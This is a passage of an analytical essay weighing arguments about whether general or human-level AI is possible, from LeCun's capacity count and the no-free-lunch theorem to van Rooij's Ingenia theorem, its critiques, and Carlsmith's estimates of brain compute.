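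But every physical system fails this test too. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits, so a computer built from all of it could compute at most 2^(10⁹⁰) of the functions, also a negligible share. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether a person is more general than a chess program, because both fail it.

Almost all the functions in the count are also patternless, so nobody could set one as a task or mark the results. The count leaves plenty of room for tasks that people could set. It doesn't rule out that a brain could learn any function with a description of up to 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. A brain probably can't learn all of these, since 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) is only an upper limit and the brain's design may exclude many of them.

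A brain's capacity also looks larger if we count only the inputs that someone actually receives. Suppose a person sees ten different images a second, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years. That is about 17 billion images, and storing a yes-or-no answer for each takes 17 billion bits. A store of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits could hold the answers for about 190,000 such tasks, even if the answers followed no pattern. A brain can't know in advance which images it will see, so it has to generalise rather than store answers. But its capacity is small only in comparison with a set of inputs, almost none of which it will ever receive.

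LeCun's calculation refutes the claim that a brain, or any other system with finite memory, is universal. It does not settle how wide a range of structured tasks a system can handle, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether a system is general.

LeCun replied to this in the earlier interview, when his host said that the brain seemed impressively good at adjusting to things. He compared us to a physicist with a container of gas. The physicist knows the pressure and temperature, which are a tiny part of the information in the positions and speeds of all the molecules, and calls the rest entropy. He said that the molecules' motion may have strong structure that people are "not wired to perceive". This claim is more interesting than the one about capacity, because it would mean that humans can't learn some structured tasks. But the count is no evidence for this, since it doesn't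 separate structured functions from the others.

### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun gave a better example, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that connects each fibre to a different place, at random but permanently. All the information still reaches the brain. LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects nearby cells to each other, and neighbouring points in a scene would now arrive far apart. He compared the cortex to a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that looks for patterns in small patches of an image.

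Here the task has as much structure as ordinary vision. A description of the scrambling takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, which is tiny compared with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. If LeCun is right, the obstacle is the brain's inductive bias, and a brain with ample capacity would still fail to learn a structured task. This was a thought experiment, and he cited no trial of anything like it. But convolutional networks do have this weakness. A fully connected network, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, learns scrambled images as well as normal ones because the order of the pixels makes no difference to it. It usually does worse than a convolutional network on normal images, since it has to learn from examples that nearby pixels are related.

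The example also shows that the answer depends heavily on whether we count tools. Nearby points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so other people could record the child's nerve signals, work out statistically which fibres belong together, and build a second device to undo the scrambling. Humans as a group could probably solve the task this way, even though the visual cortex can't adapt to it.

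### Structured tasks that people do badly

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any task they choose, such as medicine or plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then uses humans as the example of it.

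Goldfeder and colleagues' main example against the second reason is Magnus Carlsen. As the best human chess player, he shows how far people can adapt to the game, but ordinary computers now play much better. They say that even writing a program to beat him is not particularly difficult, and conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals do things humans can't do well, such as finding their way by echo. LeCun told Hindustan Times that people are also terrible at planning routes and solving equations.

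Chess and route planning have short rules and plenty of structure, and people are still bad at them. These examples show that human generality has limits even among structured tasks, which the count could not show. It is harder to tell how tight those limits are, because the examples are not a random sample of structured tasks, and most of them are famous because computers do them well.

Hassabis's reply that people invented chess also applies to chess programs, which people wrote. If tools count as part of human ability, then people with computers play chess superbly. If tools don't count, then people must also do without unlimited pens and paper, and a brain alone has a fixed memory and isn't Turing complete. So Hassabis can't appeal to unlimited memory while judging the brain alone, and LeCun can't cite Carlsen's defeats as a limit on people with computers. They seem to be talking about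 different systems for part of the argument.

Elon Musk publicly endorsed Hassabis's charge of confusing general with universal intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues reject it. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given the time and resources. They say humans can do neither. They also concede less than LeCun did on X, calling it "far from an obvious fact" that the brain is even approximately Turing complete. Their answer doesn't depend on whether it is, because a brain with finite memory, time and attention would handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems either way.

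### No free lunch

Both sides accept the no-free-lunch theorem, which Hassabis cited in his first reply. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for optimisation the next year. In the version for learning, a learner sees the right answers for some inputs and must predict the rest. All learners do equally well on the inputs they haven't seen when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning the answers.

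We can check this by hand with three-bit inputs, of which there are eight. Suppose a learner has seen five of them, and the answer was 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for 100. It must now predict the answers for 101, 110 and 111. One learner predicts that the answer will match the first bit, as it has so far, which gives 1, 1, 1. Another predicts the most common answer so far, which gives 0, 0, 0. Eight functions fit the five known answers, one for each way of filling in the other three.

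| True answers for 101, 110, 111 | Correct if the learner predicts 1, 1, 1 | Correct if the learner predicts 0, 0, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Each learner averages 50%. Any other learner would too, including one that tossed a coin, because any prediction for an unseen input is right in four of the eight cases. This holds whichever five answers the learner has seen.

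The average treats all 256 functions on three bits as equally likely. This is equivalent to choosing every answer by a coin toss, in which case the first five answers carry no information about the others. The theorem therefore has the same weakness as LeCun's count. For longer inputs, almost all the functions in the average are patternless. A learner can beat chance by a wide margin on every problem that anyone cares about and still average out to chance by doing slightly worse on the vast number of others.

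Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers "literally anything computable", calling such a goal infeasible. The theorem rules out a learner that predicts well on every function from a few examples. But it applies only to inputs the learner hasn't seen, and Hassabis's claim assumes enough data. A learner that has seen all eight inputs above can store them in a table and never make a mistake. For longer inputs, the table and the data needed to fill it grow exponentially. The obstacle to Hassabis's claim is therefore the amount of data needed, which was LeCun's original objection and doesn't depend on the theorem.

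They also put the point in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. They present this as another way of framing the theorem, but the theorem is about what data can reveal, not about energy. The energy argument also depends on each task needing its own share. Someone who learns long multiplication at school makes the effort once and can then use the method on infinitely many pairs of numbers. The effort of learning it, divided by the number of problems it can solve, also approaches zero, but here that is an advantage, because the same learning serves every problem.

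Goldfeder and colleagues say that training a system on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and can do harm when they compete for capacity. They give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think an AI that also had to fold laundry would be unlikely to match AlphaFold on proteins unless part of it had in effect become a protein specialist. Many large models send each query to a subset of their parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation. It is hard to see what would refute the claim with this exception included, because a single model that matched AlphaFold could always turn out to contain a specialist. LeCun himself told Hindustan Times that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, though he attributed this to the way language supports reasoning in all three.

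Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from planning is better because it deals with problems that have structure. In a standard planning problem, a program gets a list of facts that can be true or false, a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and a goal. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ situations, and some problems with short descriptions have exponentially long solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 64 discs would take about 585 billion years at one move a second. A planner that had to solve every structured problem would therefore sometimes need far too many steps. This is a worst-case result, and Goldfeder and colleagues say it doesn't make planning impossible in practice. They conclude that an agent can avoid the worst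 cases by limiting the environments and goals it must handle.

### Real data are compressible

Micah Goldblum and colleagues had already answered this use of the no-free-lunch theorem in 2023. They accepted the theorem, which averages over all possible problems, but denied that real problems resemble that average. They measured the complexity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any compression method gives an upper limit.

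If someone chose one of ten labels at random for each of 50,000 photographs, writing the labels down would take about 166,000 bits, and the chance that any program could save even 1,000 of those bits would be less than one in 10³⁰⁰. When a trained network predicts most of the photographs' real labels correctly, we can describe those labels by writing down the network and a list of corrections. If this description takes much less than 166,000 bits, the labels have structure that almost none of the labelings in the theorem's average have. Goldblum and colleagues compressed real data sets in this way and found a great deal of such structure.

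They also argued that one preference for simplicity can serve many fields. Networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated areas, such as tables of numbers. Language models gave higher probability to simpler sequences, even before training. A single flexible learner with a mild preference for simple solutions could do well with either a little data or a lot, whereas textbooks would have recommended a small model for a little data and a large model for a lot. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that each subject needs its own learning algorithm.

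LeCun could accept all of this and still call such a learner specialised, because a preference for simple functions is an inductive bias. But "specialised" would then describe every learner that works, and it would no longer imply that a system is narrow, since a learner with this bias could study proteins, chess and law.

The reply is weaker on how much computation learning takes. A function can be simple and still be practically impossible to learn, as with encryption using a secret key. Goldblum and colleagues are right that real data are compressible, but a learner also has to find the compression with the computation available. The successes of existing networks show that learners often can, at least in the fields where people have tried.

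A narrower bias can also save data. With the scrambled nerve, a learner whose only bias is towards simplicity would have to learn the 18.5 million bits that describe the scrambling from its examples, while one built for that arrangement of fibres would have them from the start. The advantage is much smaller for ordinary images, because "nearby points belong together" is a short rule that a general learner can pick up from fairly few examples. A specialist's advantage therefore depends on how much information in its design would take many examples to learn. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't determine that amount for proteins, laundry or anything else.

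### A machine that converses by lookup

Philosophers had been arguing about efficiency and intelligence for decades before this dispute. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour by looking up each reply in a list of conversations. It resembled the table that Aaronson later imagined, except that its programmers would include only sensible conversations. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own, since all the intelligence came from the programmers.

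Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly. He held that how a system produces its responses also matters. He didn't mind that nobody could build the machine, because his point was about what the word "intelligence" means, and the machine only has to be logically possible for that. He also considered requiring a system to produce its answers without an exponential explosion. He replied that this would give up the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly, because the requirement is about what goes on inside the system.

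In 2007 Stuart Shieber argued that the size of Block's machine matters after all if we treat the Turing test as evidence. He compared the test to an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. A judge who knows that no table of the necessary size could exist can rule out Block's machine without looking inside.

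The test doesn't have to be long to rule out a lookup table. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of new information per letter, because so much of it is predictable. On that figure, there are about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, plausible conversations of 400 letters (around 70 words), which matches Lloyd's highest estimate of the number of bits the universe can hold. At 500 letters, a table with 10¹²⁰ entries would cover only about three conversations in every 10³¹. If the judge picked one at random, the machine would almost certainly have no answer. So anything that passes a test of a few minutes must use a much more compact method to produce its answers.

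Aaronson drew the line between polynomial and exponential growth. A table of conversations grows exponentially as the conversations get longer, while a brain stays the same size. He suggested that if we feel the table doesn't understand the conversations, this difference in growth could be the reason.

He had a similar example about knowledge. When he wrote, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. "The first prime after that" describes exactly one larger number, but nobody would say that we know it. He explained that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but nobody has proved that any method is fast for the second. Primes of that size are about 30 million apart on average, so a computer would probably have to rule out millions of candidates. A description that identifies the answer isn't enough for knowledge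 if we can't work out the answer from it, and LeCun makes much the same complaint about a brain with unlimited paper.

But Aaronson and LeCun draw the line in different places. A person running a chess program by hand takes about a billion times as long as a computer, however long the game. This constant factor doesn't matter by Aaronson's standard, but by LeCun's it can determine whether a system counts as general. Aaronson's standard changes less as computers improve, but it only works for tasks that can grow, not for one of fixed size such as a single chess game or a one-hour conversation. LeCun's works for any task with a stated budget, but a system could become general by his standard just because computers got faster.

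Shieber's argument also gives efficiency a more important role than saving time or money. A system that answers far more questions than it could have stored must have found some structure in them, so its small size is evidence of how it works. But its size isn't evidence of breadth, since a pocket calculator also answers many more questions than it could store, all about arithmetic.

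## The view that human-like AI is provably out of reach

LeCun thinks people are less general than they believe, but he expects machines to reach their level. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove formally that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that machine learning can't do it in any realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look like a mind but won't behave like one under rigorous testing.

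Van Rooij and colleagues start from assumptions close to Hassabis's. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do, and that this program may run quickly, but they deny that anyone could find it. Aaronson had credited Gil Kalai with speculating the same thing, and van Rooij and colleagues published their version as a theorem in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. They are mainly worried about their own field. They want psychologists to use ideas from computing to develop theories of the mind, and they reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it.

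### An engineer with perfect data

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in much better conditions than any real one. Dr. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, drawn from the true distribution of human behaviour, D. The engineer can also freely use any machine-learning method, including those not yet invented.

Each situation is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of things people might do in situation s. In the AI-by-Learning problem, the engineer has a storage limit K and a way to draw examples from D, and must find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

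Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The engineer has to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Complexity theorists call such quantities non-negligible.

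This is a very low standard. Suppose four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, so picking at random succeeds 0.3906% of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and ε is 1/n², the program has to succeed 0.3907% of the time. If δ is 1/n, the engineer has to find such a program in only one of every thousand attempts.

Real engineers face a messier problem than Dr. Ingenia does, because they collect much of their data from the internet, often without knowing who produced it or in what situation. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound, since a problem that is intractable for Dr. Ingenia must be at least as hard for everyone else.

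### Perfect prediction or a coin toss

They derive the difficulty of AI-by-Learning from that of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human behaviour. Someone receives a size limit k and a supply of examples, each with an n-bit string x and a one-bit label y. One of two things is true:

- An efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label from x every time.
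- No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts the label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. In the second case, the best margin over a coin toss is tiny, about one in 3.3 billion when n = 1,000 and c = 1/2.

A modest number of examples contains enough information to tell these cases apart. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. If none of them can beat a coin toss by more than that margin, the chance that even one gets all 1,100 labels right is less than one in 10²⁹. Anyone who found a program of that length that fitted all 1,100 examples could therefore be practically certain of the first case, but finding such a program is hard.

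The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for solving it would therefore give a polynomial-time method, possibly one that makes random choices, for every problem in NP. This is what "intractable" means in the argument. The argument depends on an unproved assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists accept that assumption so widely that relying on it is not a serious weakness.

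### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose a learner solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. To decide an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, we would do the following:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and its label y as the human-like behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours, so random choice succeeds half the time.
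2. Run the learner on examples from the instance and keep the program it produces.
3. Test that program on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times and select the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best program does noticeably better than half, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, each run has a probability of at least δ of producing a program that beats chance by ε. Suppose δ and ε are both one in a thousand. The probability that 7,000 runs all fail is then below one in a thousand, and 40 million fresh examples per program are enough to distinguish a success rate of 50.1% from one of 50%. These numbers grow only polynomially with n. If no program of at most k bits can beat chance by more than the tiny margin, the learner can't produce one, so the best score stays close to 50%. The procedure therefore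 gives the right answer with high probability, in polynomial time. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learner can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

The reduction depends on the size limit. In the second case, a program longer than k bits might predict the labels well. If the learner could produce one, the test would wrongly indicate that a perfect short program existed. The theorem therefore covers learners whose programs must fit within the size limit set by each instance. Engineers have no reason to compress a system so tightly, and they routinely use far more parameters than the smallest adequate network needs. Cryptographers still have good reasons, separate from this proof, to think that some functions are hard to learn at any practical size.

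### What the theorem would mean for existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues argue from the theorem that nobody can claim AGI is inevitable. They say such a claim requires a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like system if one exists. This is a fair demand of someone who says success is certain, but it has less force against someone who thinks success is likely because current methods have kept improving, since people often succeed with methods that aren't guaranteed to work.

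They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one mental capacity at a time. If engineers could build and assemble all the parts in polynomial time, that would be a tractable method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. They also think language, reasoning and perception are each intractable on their own, because each has to work in an unlimited range of situations.

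Their most surprising conclusion, that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem, is hard to believe. Suppose a reply is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, and 10²⁴ different replies would be human-like. A random string then has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁷ of being one of them. If ε is one in a million, a chatbot would pass by replying sensibly to two messages in a million, and current chatbots do far better than that.

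They could answer that the situations a chatbot meets are too simple, since the standard only has to hold as n becomes large. They accept that the problem may be solvable for small n. But the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, so it can't show that any particular system has failed.

Their evidence is that AI systems often seem human-like in casual tests but behave quite differently from people in careful ones. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI closely resembles people, but a system can fail careful tests and still do much better than chance. They also predict that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", which is compatible with very high accuracy. For example, 1,000 bits can describe about 10³⁰¹ different situations. If all were equally common, a system that made one mistake in a billion would be wrong in about 10²⁹² of them.

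### Which distribution?

The main objection to the proof, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that D has two meanings. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. It then couldn't be used to solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction.

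The two claims have a different logical form:

- The reduction proves that for every polynomial-time learner there is some distribution on which it fails.
- The conclusion about AGI requires that every polynomial-time learner fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy noted that the first amounts to saying that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s. He compared the step from the first to the second with a mistake about SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. SAT is NP-complete in general, but it is easy when each clause of the formula has only two variables, so showing that a particular kind of formula is hard requires examining its structure.

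Guerzhoy also showed that the argument would make tasks that computers can already learn intractable. The mathematics refers to people only in the name of the distribution. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same proof implies that learning to classify them is intractable, yet a convolutional network did this well in 2012. He gave an even simpler example in case someone replied that engineers had somehow solved an intractable problem. The same argument would make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones by their average brightness, which a computer can obviously learn to do.

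The objection also undermines the lower bound. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues didn't show that the first effect outweighs the second, so the real problem could be easier than the one they analysed.

One possible defence of the proof is that nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour, so an engineer can't choose a learner to match it exactly and needs one that works for a range of distributions. But the engineer knows a good deal about that range. Photographs contain objects made of parts, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and most sentences are grammatical. The set of distributions that fit these facts is much smaller than the set in the proof, and nobody has shown that learning is intractable over the smaller set.

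### Repairing the proof

A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to use in mathematics, and Guerzhoy thinks this is a fundamental barrier. Saying that human behaviour is almost arbitrary isn't enough. A fast program can generate pairs of inputs and scrambled outputs from a cryptographic hash function, and a learner can't feasibly work out the rule from those pairs. But a proof about people would have to show that something similar occurs naturally in human behaviour.

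One possible argument for this view is that people can follow algorithms. Someone with pen and paper could compute a hash, so human behaviour includes some examples that are hard to learn from. Guerzhoy replied that people have limited working memory and usually write down the intermediate steps. Learning may be easy if the data include those steps, and without them the problem becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. The data might also include a computer program for the same algorithm, which a learner could use.

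The theorem's low standard makes this repair even harder. People almost never compute hashes by hand, so a program could fail in every such case and still beat chance by a wide margin across everything else people do. The repair would work only if the hard examples made up nearly all of human behaviour.

Another difficulty is inductive bias, meaning whatever is built into a learner before it sees any data. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves like a person, so there is a very fast "learner" that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but it exists, so it is false that every possible learner fails on human behaviour. A correct theorem would have to limit what is built into the learner. Real learners fall between one with the whole answer built in, which makes the problem trivial, and one with nothing built in, which has to cope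 with every distribution and is covered by the original theorem.

Children are in between too. They learn to behave like other people within a couple of decades, from far fewer examples than exponential growth would require. Evolution may have taken hundreds of millions of years to give them the right biases, and engineers may never find anything as good. The Ingenia theorem can't settle whether they will, because it doesn't measure how much knowledge engineers lack or how hard that knowledge is to acquire.

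Guerzhoy's paper leaves open whether learning human behaviour is tractable. He also agreed that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

In a later paper about combining psychology with AI, van Rooij and Guest still described AI systems as decoys that "cannot scale". They argued that engineers build each system in hours, months or years, which is far too little time to give it people's range of abilities. But this follows only if the time needed to learn human behaviour grows exponentially, and Guerzhoy objects that they haven't shown this. They also have a complaint that doesn't depend on the theorem. Radboud University reported that they compared AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood what caused the tides. Good predictions aren't necessarily an explanation, and this would be true of AI models even if they imitated people perfectly.

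### Minds as complex systems

The Ingenia theorem is a claim of infeasibility, since it allows that a human-like program exists. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. But the brain is a complex system, and they say no mathematics can predict such systems well enough. The computer scientist William Rapaport analysed their argument in a 2023 review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

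They use "complex system" to mean roughly one whose behaviour doesn't average out over time and depends on more of its past than the last step or two, so past statistics are a poor guide to what it will do next. They apply this to conversation as well, and say there is no distribution from which engineers could sample adequate training data. Van Rooij and colleagues instead assume that the engineer has a perfect supply of samples, and locate the difficulty in the search.

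Rapaport replied that Landgrebe and Smith's book uses "cannot" in two senses, to mean either that no currently known mathematical method can model a complex system or that no such method could ever exist. They need the second sense, and they cite the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. But Turing's proof covers every possible method, whereas Landgrebe and Smith examine the methods available now and argue that each fails. They then cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that would be needed. Rapaport noted that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have ruled out calculus in the same way.

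A survey of existing methods also has to be complete, and he found a gap in theirs. They say there are three types of mathematical logic a computer can use. He listed three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at the university where he and Smith both work had used in AI for some 40 years.

Rapaport's other reply was that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Human drivers don't have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith want from self-driving cars. Rapaport thought the cars should be compared with human drivers on the total number of serious accidents. He also distinguished emulating a person, by going through the same internal steps, from simulating one, by producing the same outputs in any way that works. Most AI researchers want only simulation, and since people differ, a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range.

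Landgrebe and Smith argue that approximate models should fail too, because their errors grow exponentially. This happens in many physical systems, but its effect depends on how far ahead someone needs to predict. Suppose an error of one part in a million doubles every day. After ten days it is about one part in a thousand, which may be usable, and after twenty it is as large as the thing predicted. A forecaster who takes new measurements each day never has to rely on the twenty-day forecast. People handle conversations and traffic similarly, by watching what happens and correcting themselves.

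Rapaport showed that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved their conclusion, but he didn't prove the opposite. He accepts that some parts of thinking might turn out to be uncomputable, though none of the arguments for this have convinced him.

### Errors that are certain and errors that are common

Two theorems about language models show how much can depend on a result's exact wording. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that every language model must sometimes give false answers. They represented the truth as a function f that gives the correct answer to each prompt, and defined a hallucination as any answer from the model that differs from f's.

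Their proof uses the same trick as Legg's sequence that defeats any given predictor. They list all the models that some procedure could produce, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible prompts. They then define f so that its answer to the first prompt differs from h₁'s, its answer to the second differs from those of both h₁ and h₂, and its answer to the hundredth differs from those of the first hundred models. Like Legg's sequence, f is computable. The hundredth model is wrong on the hundredth prompt and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors. More training can't help, because the improved model is already on the list.

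In 2025 Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accepted the theorem but proved that the probability of a false answer can be made as small as anyone likes, given enough training data of sufficient quality. The probabilities of all possible prompts add up to 1, so for any target, such as 99.9%, some finite set of prompts accounts for at least that share of use. A model that has stored the right answers to those prompts will be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, even if it is wrong about all the infinitely many others.

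Both theorems are true. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that no model is right about everything for every possible truth, while Suzuki and colleagues proved that for any truth and any pattern of use, some model is right nearly all the time. A model that is right about the first million prompts on Xu and colleagues' list must come after the millionth place in their list of models, and it will still make infinitely many errors on later prompts.

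Neither result establishes how often a real chatbot will be wrong. The first doesn't bound the error rate, and it defines the truth as a function designed to make the listed models fail. The second doesn't limit the amount of data, and when answers follow no pattern, a learner would need about as many examples as a lookup table has rows.

### What to check in an impossibility proof

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen impossibility claims relevant to AI and found that some were too specific to be useful or depended on unstated assumptions. Whether such a result applies to a real system usually depends on which learners it covers, what situations they must handle, how accurate they must be, and what resources they may use.

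| Claim | Learners or models | Situations | Accuracy | Resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | any learner whose program fits in K bits | every distribution that a fast program can generate | slightly better than chance | polynomial time |
| Landgrebe and Smith | models that use known mathematics | human brains and their surroundings | close to exact prediction | no limit |
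| Xu and colleagues | every model on a computable list | a truth chosen to defeat the list | only finitely many errors | no limit |
| Suzuki and colleagues | at least one suitable learner | any truth, weighted by how often prompts occur | any error rate above zero | as much data as necessary |

The first thing to check is whether the learners in the proof can start with useful knowledge. A proof that covers only learners that start with none doesn't apply to a network whose designers chose its structure to suit images or language. If a proof covers every learner, including those with the answer built in, it has to show that no adequate program exists.

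If a proof allows the distribution of situations to be chosen after the learner is known, there is always one on which that learner does badly. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, a proof has to fix the distribution first and use some fact about people that makes their behaviour hard to learn.

A definition can set the required accuracy without stating it. Brcic and Yampolskiy listed the claim that AI systems are unexplainable, marked it as unproved, and noted that it treats an explanation as a proof. Most people would accept much less than a proof from a doctor or a mechanic. Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that the impossibility results based on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. The lack of a guarantee matters if a single failure would be disastrous, but it leaves open whether engineers can make failures very rare.

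Applying the resource limit to a particular machine requires numbers that NP-hardness doesn't supply. Even if someone repaired the Ingenia theorem to cover human behaviour, an engineer would still need to know how long a description of an ordinary human situation is, and how many operations learning would take at that length.

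## The view that general AI is feasible because its cost can be bounded

Proving that a task is infeasible requires ruling out every method, whereas one method that works within the available resources is enough to prove it feasible. Showing that one method needs too many resources therefore doesn't prove the task infeasible, because another may need far fewer. For example, a lookup table for multiplying large numbers would be too big to be practical, but long multiplication works.

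Several people have argued in this way that engineers can build human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so engineers can probably do it too before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it.

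Neither argument estimates how much computation general AI would need. Birds prove that flight is possible, but an aeroplane designer also needs to know how powerful the engine must be. Later writers tried to estimate the computation needed, first to run a brain and then to produce one.

### Running a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, if it had the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation.

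Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that starts from the brain's parts and estimates how much detail a model of them would need. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses passes on one signal a second, and ten operations are enough to model the effect of each signal. The total is then 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible.

Another method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He trusted this method less, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

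Carlsmith also used the brain's energy use to estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to reproduce the effect of each erasure, a computer needs no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. He didn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thought it unlikely that the true requirement was higher.

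Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He pointed out that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. A feasibility argument only has to show that some amount is enough, which he noted is easier than showing that it is necessary, since a more efficient program might do the same work with less.

By this estimate, the computation was already affordable when Carlsmith wrote. A single V100 chip did about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $10,000, so ten of them would reach 10¹⁵ for about $100,000. Memory could be a harder problem. He mentioned a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

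These figures leave out the computation needed to develop the software. Carlsmith gave the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A bound on the total computation needed for human-level AI must also include the search for a program that works.

### Running evolution again

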